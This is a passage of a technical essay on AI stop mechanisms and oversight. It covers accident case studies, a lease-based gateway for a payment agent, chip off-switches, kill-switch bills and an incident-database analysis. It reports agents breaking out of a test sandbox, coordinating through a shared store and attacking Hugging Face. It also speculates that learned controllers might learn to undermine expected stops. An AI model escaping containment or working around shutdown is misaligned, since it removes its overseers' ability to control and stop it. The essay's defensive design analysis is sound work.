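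An engineer could run such a test on a warehouse robot by switching off the operator's station at random moments while the network drives, and measuring how far the robot travels before it stops. If every stop succeeded, 299 independent trials would support a failure rate below 1%, and at one stop a minute they would take about five hours. The network's computer should keep sending commands at its full rate throughout, so that the test can also reveal any resource the computer shares with the supervisor.

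The engineer could then continue training the network with these stops included and repeat the trials. If stops reduce the network's reward, it might learn to drive where the radio signal is strong, which would be harmless. It might also learn to drive faster before an expected stop, which would make stopping distances longer than in the first trials.

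## Accident reports on safety functions and stop channels

Outside test programmes, links fail and stops happen at unplanned times. If an accident results, investigators may examine the stop channel in detail and find out which design assumption was wrong. The cases here range from a 1980s radiotherapy machine to driverless taxis, and only the taxis had learned controllers.

### A radiotherapy machine without separate interlocks

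The Therac-25 treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable first had to move into place. Without the target, the strong beam would give the patient a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had hardware interlocks to guard against a wrong set-up, but the manufacturer left this job on the Therac-25 to the software that also ran the machine. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) notes that no hardware interlocks or supervisory circuits backed up the software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

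In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a Therac-25 corrected the treatment type on the screen faster than the program could handle. The machine then fired the strong beam with the turntable in the position for electrons. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks limited the consequences. Such a direct comparison of one fault with and without independent protection is unusual.

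The Therac-25's software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte counter was not zero. The program added one to the counter on each pass, and a byte returns to zero after 255, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. In the last of the six accidents, the operator pressed a button during one of those passes. A hundred tests at random moments would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing this fault.

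The machine also did not latch into a shutdown after every fault. After some faults it only paused, and the operator could resume treatment with a single key. In the first Tyler accident, it paused after delivering an overdose and displayed an obscure error number. The operator was used to frequent harmless pauses, so she pressed the key, and the patient received a second overdose.

One of the later changes added a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Like the warehouse robot's laser scanner, the circuit measures the danger directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the cause.

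Leveson's *Medical Devices* cautions that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete. Three decades later, Leveson's *The Therac-25* adds that where hardware backups are still used, software often controls them. A reviewer who finds an interlock on a drawing should therefore check whether software controls it.

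### The blowout preventer on the seabed

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well reached the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing eleven people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why the blowout preventer, a stack of devices on the seabed that can close around the drillpipe or cut through it, failed to seal the well.

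The preventer had an automatic emergency function, known as the deadman, that was meant to cut the pipe and seal the well if three conditions held at once: no power or communication from the rig, no communication between the preventer's two control pods, and no hydraulic pressure from the rig. Requiring all three makes spurious trips unlikely. Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to complete the sequence.

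Unlike a relay that opens when its current stops, the deadman needed energy to act. Batteries powered the computers and valves, and pressurised fluid drove the shears, so an empty battery could disable the deadman without anyone noticing.

This probably happened to one of the pods. The board believes that faulty wiring falsely indicated to the pod that the rig's power and communication had failed. The pod then used its own battery to monitor for the loss of hydraulic pressure, and had drained the battery before the day of the accident.

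In the other pod, the valve that operated the shears had two coils for reliability, each strong enough to open it alone. The coils were miswired so that their magnetic fields cancelled out, and the valve stayed shut when both were working. The board concludes that the valve probably opened on the day of the accident only because another battery had failed, which left one coil to act by itself.

The shears then closed on a pipe that had moved off-centre. A few minutes earlier, the crew had closed a different device around the pipe and stopped the flow. This left the pressure much higher inside the pipe than outside. The board calculated that this difference could have bent the pipe sideways. Part of the pipe lay beyond the blades, so the shears punctured it without sealing the well, and oil began to flow again.

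If this reconstruction is right, the emergency function reopened a well that the crew had just closed. The well might not have stayed closed for long anyway, because the pipe still led up to a burning rig.

A crew member also pressed the emergency disconnect button within minutes of the explosion, but there was no sign that the command took effect. The disconnect needed power and hydraulic fluid from the rig, and the explosion had probably already cut both.

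Tests on the recovered equipment provide strong evidence about the wiring and batteries, but the board inferred the sequence of events on the seabed. Drilling Contractor reports that earlier investigations assumed the pipe had buckled days later. The board calls its version the most likely and does not rule out every alternative, but the wiring faults are serious whichever version is correct.

Routine tests could not have found these faults. The crew regularly closed the shears through a low-pressure valve for normal operation, but the emergency sequence used a separate high-pressure valve, which no regulation required anyone to test. After the accident, the industry standard called for a test that cuts power and hydraulic supply to the whole preventer. The preventer passes if any one of the four computers works, so the test can miss faults in the other three.

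Suppose each pod has a 20% chance of being dead, independently of the other. Both are dead in 4% of preventers, so 96% pass a test of the whole system. Exactly one pod works in 32%, so a third of the preventers that pass have already lost their redundancy. The manufacturer's factory procedure avoids this problem by testing each computer separately. It also removes the supplies in both orders, which should expose a pod that wrongly registers one of them as missing. The board says neither the faulty valve nor the faulty pod could have passed this procedure. For much the same reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had required separate tests of two trip devices after the Salem failures.

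In all of the rig's drilling before 20 April, the crew used pipe thicker than the shears could reliably cut, so even a perfect trigger would not have ensured a cut.

### A drone that did not turn back

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight. FlightGlobal reports that this happened about 75 minutes after takeoff. The aircraft should have returned to its base by itself. A Navy captain quoted in The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) said it instead flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station, which took about half an hour according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fighters Nearly Sent to Intercept Runaway Drone That Veered Off Course*.

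The published accounts leave the cause unclear. The Navy reported a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedure. The Register mentions a user action that contributed, while IEEE Spectrum attributes the loss of control itself to software. If one fault both cut the link and disabled the return, the lost-link function shared a component with the link whose failure it was supposed to handle, and the remedy would be a separate trigger. If the return program had been wrong all along, deliberately cutting the link over a test range could have revealed the error.

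The second ground station probably saved the aircraft, and it could help only because the aircraft's receiver still worked. A lost-link procedure inside the autopilot can fail when the autopilot does, which is why test ranges require an independent termination system.

FlightGlobal reports that flights resumed on 10 October with updated software and operating restrictions, and that the Fire Scout had by then passed 1,000 hours of flight tests. Those hours provide little evidence about the return function, which acts only when the link is lost.

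### A robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) gives a timeline assembled from reports that Cruise commissioned. In the table, time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit her.

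| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode |
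| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The car had a brief chance to avoid the first collision. At 8.2 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 4.2 metres to stop. That leaves 2.4 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, for the car to react and the brakes to engage. The Cruise car took more than half a second to send the braking command. Koopman also reports that the car had tracked the pedestrian stopping in the next lane and had predicted paths consistent with a collision there, but did not treat this as a warning.

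The second movement was a safety function designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition after the supposed side impact. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the technical report by the consultancy Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Yet Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. This fits Leveson and Turner's observation thirty years earlier that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit some condition, not from coding errors.

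The car's first stop, which had no latch, lasted about a twentieth of a second. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the car should have needed at least their approval to move. They might well have refused, since the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The drawback of requiring approval is that cars would block a lane after every harmless bump, and Cruise was already in conflict with the city over congestion.

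A much cruder check ended the dragging, although the car never recognised that anyone was underneath. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and the car slowed to a halt because it could no longer move as commanded. Without this check, it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

The technical account depends on documents that Cruise paid for. The report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, names Cruise and General Motors as joint clients and excludes the safety of the cars from its scope. Smith (2024) criticises it for omitting General Motors' internal discussions. But Exponent's report says that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. A company has little reason to publish such an admission unless it is true, so the main facts are probably reliable.

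### Stops that leave people stuck

In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's driverless cars came to a halt at a number of junctions. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and waiting cars added to the congestion.

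A queue of this kind grows quickly. Suppose the assistants can answer 300 requests an hour and usually receive 60. If a power cut raises the number to 600, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and a car that asks for help after one hour waits another hour for an answer. This is a common-cause failure, since all the cars depend on the same power grid and the same staff. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed with fewer confirmations. This shortens the queue, but it relies more on the learned controller's judgement at the junctions where a person used to check it.

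A stop can also trap people next to a hazard. In August 2013, smoke and a burning smell entered a London Underground train as it was leaving Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the emergency alarms, and the train stopped partly alongside the platform with its side doors locked. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that fear spread because passengers noticed little or no response to the alarms and could not open the doors. About a dozen people, including children, climbed out through the gaps between the carriages in the roughly four minutes before staff opened the doors.

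The alarm worked as its designers intended. A stationary train with locked doors protects passengers from falling onto the track but not from smoke, and those who climbed out risked a fall or an electric shock. After the train stopped, someone needed to tell the passengers what was happening and release the doors on the platform side. In a tunnel, it is often safer for a train with an active alarm to continue to the next station.

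Perez describes a stop channel that failed because nobody used it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Nothing suggests the button was defective. A reliability calculation for the button and its wiring would have given an excellent result, because such a calculation leaves out the person who has to press the button. An automatic trigger, such as a sensor for something caught in the steps, would not have depended on the riders.

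### An automatic function that kept taking back control

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, meant to keep the nose from rising too far. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It did so without a command from the pilots, so in effect it supervised human controllers.

The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain trimmed it up again with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS could start again. He countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents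 killed 346 people.

A single faulty sensor need not cause a fatal accident if the function that relies on it can do only limited harm. MCAS could repeatedly move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, with no limit on the total, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the simulator tests behind this assumption left out the other alerts that a faulty sensor sets off.

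The pilots could override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and the Ethiopian crew used them. But the same motor drove the pilots' electric trim, so the switches also removed the easiest way to undo what MCAS had done. The crew now had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which the force of the air made extremely hard at their speed. Power later returned to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

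Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than a few degrees. MCAS can act only once per event, and the pilots can always overcome it with the column. Similarly, a false reading can make a supervisor above a learned controller hazardous if the supervisor acts on one sensor, has no limit on its actions, and gives people no way to overrule it. But the learned controller must not be able to use any means of overruling the supervisor.

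### Sorting the causes

Most of these accidents have several causes, and the table gives the one whose removal would probably have helped most.

| Case | Main cause | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | shared component | the program that sets up the beam can also guard against a wrong set-up |
| Deepwater Horizon | untested channel | a successful closure shows that the emergency function works |
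| Fire Scout | unclear; a shared component or an untested channel | the autopilot will run its return program when the link fails |
| Cruise car | wrong picture of the situation | the car can tell what it has hit |
| Waymo cars | shared component | cars will need remote help at different times |
| Holland Park train | unsafe safe state | passengers are safest in a stationary, locked train |
| Escalator | nobody triggered the stop | somebody nearby will press the button |
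| Boeing 737 MAX | excessive authority | pilots will recognise a false activation within seconds |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Cruise car pulled over because of a wrong picture of the situation, but pulling over was also an unsafe safe state. A designer who assumes that the car will sometimes misjudge a collision would add a latch instead of trying to perfect the sensors. The 737 MAX also fits under a wrong picture of the situation, but "excessive authority" seems the better label because sensors will always fail occasionally, whereas Boeing could choose how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

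A change that would have prevented harm in one accident can cause harm in another. Giving the supervisor more authority would have helped the Therac-25's patients, but it was fatal on the 737 MAX. A strict latch might have spared the woman under the Cruise car, but it would have left more Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. An engineer who takes a rule from one accident report should check what it would have done in the other accidents.

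### Successful stops seldom appear in the record

These cases don't give a failure rate because they leave out the successful trips. Suppose that one kind of stop channel has ten known failures in 100,000 trips and another has two in 200. The second has fewer failures but a higher failure rate, 1% compared with 0.01%. Waymo's figure of 7,000 junctions supplies part of the missing number, although it does not show how many cars got stuck.

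A successful stop can still be recorded as a mishap. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes a later Fire Scout that could not lock on to its ship's landing system. After several attempts, the operators protected the ship and its crew by moving the aircraft a safe distance away and ending the flight over the sea.

The opposite error, counting a failed stop as a successful one, is more worrying. In the hours after the San Francisco accident, Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit the pedestrian. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, they did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A list of incidents compiled from such statements would have contained this error.

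The reports also cover a narrow range of controllers. Faulty programs, wiring and sensors defeated the stops described here, and none of the controllers had an incentive to keep running. The reports are good evidence that a shared component or an untested channel can defeat a stop without such an incentive, but they don't show how much sooner a controller that benefits from those weaknesses would find them.

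## Stopping software agents in proposals, incident counts and law

A language-model agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program, which often run on different companies' servers. The program uses its accounts and tools to carry out the model's requests, such as sending an email or changing a file. A stop therefore has to keep the program from carrying out further requests, but it can't recall emails already sent.

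### A gateway that holds the credentials

Engineers can put a supervisor between the model's requests and the accounts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a design for agents that manage cloud servers. The agent submits a form listing the resources it wants to change, the operations, and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It has no open command line, and only a separate component, the execution gate, has the authority to make the change.

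Fixed rules in such a gate miss some dangerous requests. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent with permission to prune old backups misreads the folder name "active" and deletes the database's only active restore points. The command is well formed and within the agent's permissions. He and Yu therefore have a panel of other language models vote on each request before the gate acts. The panel may catch such mistakes, but nobody can check it exhaustively, the way an engineer can check a small state machine.

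Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model reads invoices and produces requests such as "pay €1,800 to supplier 12 for invoice 4471". Only the gateway, a short program on a separate server, has the bank credentials. It makes a payment only if the supplier is on a list the agent cannot edit, the amount is at most €2,000, nobody has paid the invoice yet, and the gateway holds a valid lease.

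Each lease lasts 60 seconds, counted from when the gateway requests it. The gateway requests a new lease every 20 seconds by sending a fresh random number to a renewal server in the finance department, which signs the number and returns it. The server renews automatically as long as an employee has confirmed within the past hour that they are monitoring the payments.

### What happens when renewal stops

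Suppose the last lease starts at 10:00:00 and the employee presses stop five seconds later. The server stops renewing the lease and sends the gateway a stop command. Payments stop at once if the command arrives, and at 10:01:00 if it doesn't. In the second case, at one payment every five seconds, the agent could make eleven more payments worth up to €22,000 in total before the lease expires.

A shorter lease would reduce this amount but cause more spurious trips, as with the robot's heartbeat. A spending limit, which plays the same role as the robot's speed cap, works better. If the gateway pays out at most €5,000 on any one lease, the company can lose no more than that after the last renewal, however fast the agent works.

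When the lease expires, the agent's payments may be at different stages.

| Stage at 10:01:00 | What the gateway does | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| waiting in the gateway's queue | holds the payment | approve or delete it |
| sent to the bank, no answer yet | asks the bank for its status | resolve it if the bank has no clear answer |
| accepted by the bank for 4 p.m. | cancels it or lets it run, by a rule set in advance | check that the cancellation worked |
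| completed | records it | ask the recipient for the money back if it was wrong |

The first row depends on when the gateway checks the lease. If it checks only when it accepts a request, 30 queued payments will still go out after the lease expires, so it has to check again immediately before sending each one. If a payment gets no answer, sending it again might pay the supplier twice. A unique number on each payment lets the bank recognise the duplicate. The gateway needs the bank credentials to cancel a scheduled payment, so the expired lease must block the agent's requests but not the gateway's own short list of clean-up actions.

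The model keeps running after the lease expires, and may keep producing requests or seek payment of the invoices another way, such as by emailing someone in accounts. If the company runs five copies of the agent through one gateway, the expired lease stops payments from all of them. With five gateways, the server has to end five leases, and the possible loss rises to €25,000 unless the gateways share one limit. If an employee once gave a copy the bank password for a quick test, the lease doesn't stop that copy from using it.

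An incident in July 2026 shows how agents can get around such a gateway. During an internal test of cyber capabilities, OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change, and that 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A lease at OpenAI would have stopped the attack only if the agents' route to the internet had depended on it.

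### The payment agent's safe state

"No new payments" is a good safe state for an afternoon, but a worse one towards the end of the month, when wages and rent are due. The company could keep a conventional program ready as the backup controller, to pay a fixed list of wages, rent and taxes that a person has approved. The finance department should run this program occasionally to make sure it still works.

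Stopping in the middle of a job can also cause problems. If the agent has bought dollars to pay an American supplier and the lease expires before the payment, the company is left with dollars it doesn't need. An agent that moves customer records between two databases might leave some customers in both or in neither. The gateway can prevent this by treating such steps as one job, which it either completes or reverses before stopping. Like the stirred reactor, the agent then needs a shutdown sequence, which somebody has to write before the agent starts work. Software agents have no general safe state, because which state is safe depends on what their work has already started.

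### Which plug to pull

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations that build or run AI agents, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC recommends restricting what agents can access, running them in isolated environments, logging their activity and keeping people involved in oversight. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*, organisations should also be able to quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly.

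An organisation that follows this advice has to decide how to shut an agent down. Perez lists six places where someone can intervene in a running agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What can continue after a stop there |
|---|---|---|
| the model's output | model provider | instructions already issued |
| the connection to tools and services | company using the agent | the program may find another route |
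| the server running the agent's program | that company or its cloud provider | the program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| the servers running the model | model provider | the program and its pending requests |
| the chips | chip maker or regulator | work on chips already delivered |
| the power supply | utility or data centre | effects outside the data centre |

The payment gateway, in the second row, is usually the best place for a company to start because it controls the connection and can cut off one agent without affecting anyone else's connection. Cutting the power affects everything in the building and may destroy the logs that investigators need, and the bank will still carry out the payments scheduled for 4 p.m.

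### Off-switches in AI chips

Several researchers have proposed leases for the chips that run large AI models. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block generates a random number and checks for a licence with a valid signature over that number. Without a licence, the blocks stop the chip from working. This design is meant to make physical tampering much harder, because an attacker would have to defeat so many blocks. Perez also quotes an April 2025 report by Petrie and Onni Aarne about a version in firmware, the chip's built-in software, which would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator.

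This design has the right default, and a model running on the chip cannot forge a licence if the signing key is stored off the chip. The main difficulty is choosing how long a licence should last. With weekly licences, a dangerous system could run for up to seven days after the regulator decides to stop it. If licences lasted only one minute, a brief fault at the licence server could shut down data centres around the world, which would be a much larger common-cause failure than Waymo's queue of waiting cars.

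A chip-level switch is therefore better suited to slow problems, such as stolen chips or a model running in an unauthorised data centre. It would be a poor way to stop a payment agent because it would also interrupt service for every other customer on the same chip. It wouldn't stop the agent's ordinary program, which can run on almost any computer, and it wouldn't work on chips already in use that lack the security blocks.

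### Objections to a shutdown requirement

Members of the US Congress have introduced several bills that would require shutdown capabilities. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI developers to be able to stop their models' output, cut off users and shut down the system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after an incident. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, lawmakers cite the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety planning can't rely on developers' voluntary commitments alone.

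One objection is that an AI system has no single off switch. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill doesn't require one, because the company would carry out the order and the government would have no button or direct access to developers' servers. The company can stop a model that runs only on its own servers, but if anyone can download the model, the company cannot stop copies on other people's computers. Banks and hospitals can still control what an agent does to their systems, wherever the model runs.

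Another objection is that other services depend on the system. Senator Rand Paul raised it against a different bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. If many hospitals check prescriptions with one model, a shutdown removes the check from all of them at once. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, including slowing a system down or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. That is a reasonable reply if the hospitals have practised changing over. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the shutdown, and it probably runs on the same provider's servers.

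The events of June 2026 support both the objection and the case for graduated measures. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. A more selective switch would have cut off fewer people.

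The same episode made the possibility of abuse more concrete. A paper summarised in a University of Surrey press release calls the danger a "foreign kill switch". It recommends running frontier AI locally and negotiating access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Criminals might also want the switch, since they could use it to threaten a shutdown.

The House bill offers some protection. The Secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the order must be proportionate, and the company can appeal. But an appeal to the Secretary doesn't suspend the order, and if the Secretary fails to decide within five days, the appeal counts as rejected. For chips, a designer could require signatures from two out of three independent bodies, so that no single body could stop the chips by refusing to sign or keep them running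 on its own.

Kennedy's bill would avoid government abuse by leaving the decision to the companies, but a company has a financial reason to wait. The House bill covers systems that earn at least $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. Its maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, so disobeying could be cheaper than complying if a system earns more than $7.3 billion a year. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

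### How often somebody stopped a harmful system

To find out what stops harmful AI systems in practice, Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the remaining 1,400 independently. Removing incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

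In 972 of these, or 80%, Perez found no stop. In the other 241, an institution usually did the stopping.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| a company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| an order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| a court order | 41 |
| a platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| a technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The database, like the accident reports, seldom includes successful stops, so the 80% is not a failure rate for stop mechanisms. The figure also depends on the coding rules, which don't count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete as a stop. Under this rule, there was no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service days after one hit a child. However, Uber's suspension of its test programme in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian, is counted as a stop. This may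 be because the programme was still running and could have caused more harm, but that was also true of the mall's robots.

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, and Perez recorded whether the missing element was technical or legal. Perez classed it as legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use.

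| | Possible but absent | Technical element missing | Legal element missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 64 | 51 (80%) | 13 |
| Informational harm | 286 | 50 (17%) | 236 |
| Societal harm | 143 | 14 (10%) | 129 |
| Economic harm | 139 | 11 (8%) | 128 |
| Agentic systems | 35 | 30 (86%) | 5 |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 59 | 25 (42%) | 34 |
| Other systems | 538 | 71 (13%) | 467 |

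The first four rows divide the 632 incidents by type of harm, and the last three divide them by how autonomously the system acted. The gaps were mostly technical for physical harms and agentic systems, and mostly legal for informational, societal and economic harms. This is weak evidence that agents like the payment agent need better switches more than new laws, because only 6 of the 30 agentic systems with a technical gap were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. The row for physical harm also includes chatbots and similar systems, which account for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases involving self-harm or bad medical advice.

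The legal share depends partly on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because no law required anyone to remove them across borders. A reader who thinks the real problem is the lack of a reliable way to detect such content would classify many of these cases as technical. Perez also did not preregister the breakdown by harm and autonomy, and describes it as exploratory.

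Comparing the two models' answers shows where the classification was uncertain. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules fixed before the final step. He also re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the classification of five.

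Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise car that police had stopped pulled away from an officer. In the other incident, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempt to correct it. Neither is good evidence that a system was trying to avoid a shutdown. The data also end before the attack on Hugging Face, so they provide little information about the agents of late 2026.

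### Forty instruments, seven with binding stops

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's law concern stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly concern ending a service or its use. In California, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

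Thirteen of the forty entries are state laws about companion chatbots that address roughly the same problem. Counting them as one entry would make the proportion seven out of 28. The survey also leaves out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it doesn't show how strictly the law regulates stopping a driverless car.

Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies order a suspension or recall. Both laws are clearer than most about who may demand a stop, but Perez found no instrument that provides for stopping an agent in several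 places at once. No law in force covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on.

### Independence and lost communication in current laws and bills

A law can require a stop function without requiring either of the properties that make it dependable. The table shows the legal position in early October 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Independent of the controlled system? | Default on lost communication? |
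|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | adopted, main duties postponed | only in a non-binding recital | no |
| EU Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 | a given stop command must take effect; no separate channel prescribed | yes, the result must be safe |
| California's order of 18 September | review under way | independent checks of the switch under study | no |
| AI Kill Switch Act | introduced in the House | no | no |
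| AI Emergency Button Act | fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate | not in Kennedy's public summary | not in Kennedy's public summary |

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system can intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act doesn't define a safe state. Recital 73, which explains the article but is not binding, refers to built-in constraints that the system cannot override. This comes close to requiring independence, and would be more useful in the article itself. The provider has to build the stop function and the organisation using the system assigns the people who can operate it, but, as Perez notes, no public authority may press the button.

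Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports new dates of 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, 2 August 2028. The payment agent might never fall under Article 14, because the Act treats only certain uses as high-risk, and paying suppliers is not obviously one of them.

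The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets more specific rules for the warehouse robot. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and the failure of a wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely, and they must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. These rules specify the result and leave the design to technical standards. They come closest to what a reviewer of the robot would ask for, but they apply to machinery and so don't cover a software agent that only moves money.

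CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that officials and outside experts have until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. California's order doesn't yet require a switch. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that one idea under review is for an independent organisation to keep verifying that the switch works. This would help with untested channels like the one on the Deepwater Horizon, provided that the organisation tests each route to a shutdown separately, but it would not by itself make the switch independent of the model.

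The AI Kill Switch Act treats interference with a shutdown as an incident that can justify an emergency order. It doesn't require a design that prevents such interference, so the order might depend on the mechanism that has just failed. The House bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied once the agents had reached the open internet. The bill might not cover an unreleased model at all, because it applies to technology that a company makes available to others. The sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack, which may explain why the text fits the incident poorly.

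Kennedy tried to speed up the AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September by asking for the Senate's unanimous consent, but Paul blocked the request by objecting. Paul suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. In the summary A News quotes, Kennedy says anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States must give it a kill switch. A developer could meet that description with a stop command that passes through the agent's own program and does nothing if the connection fails.
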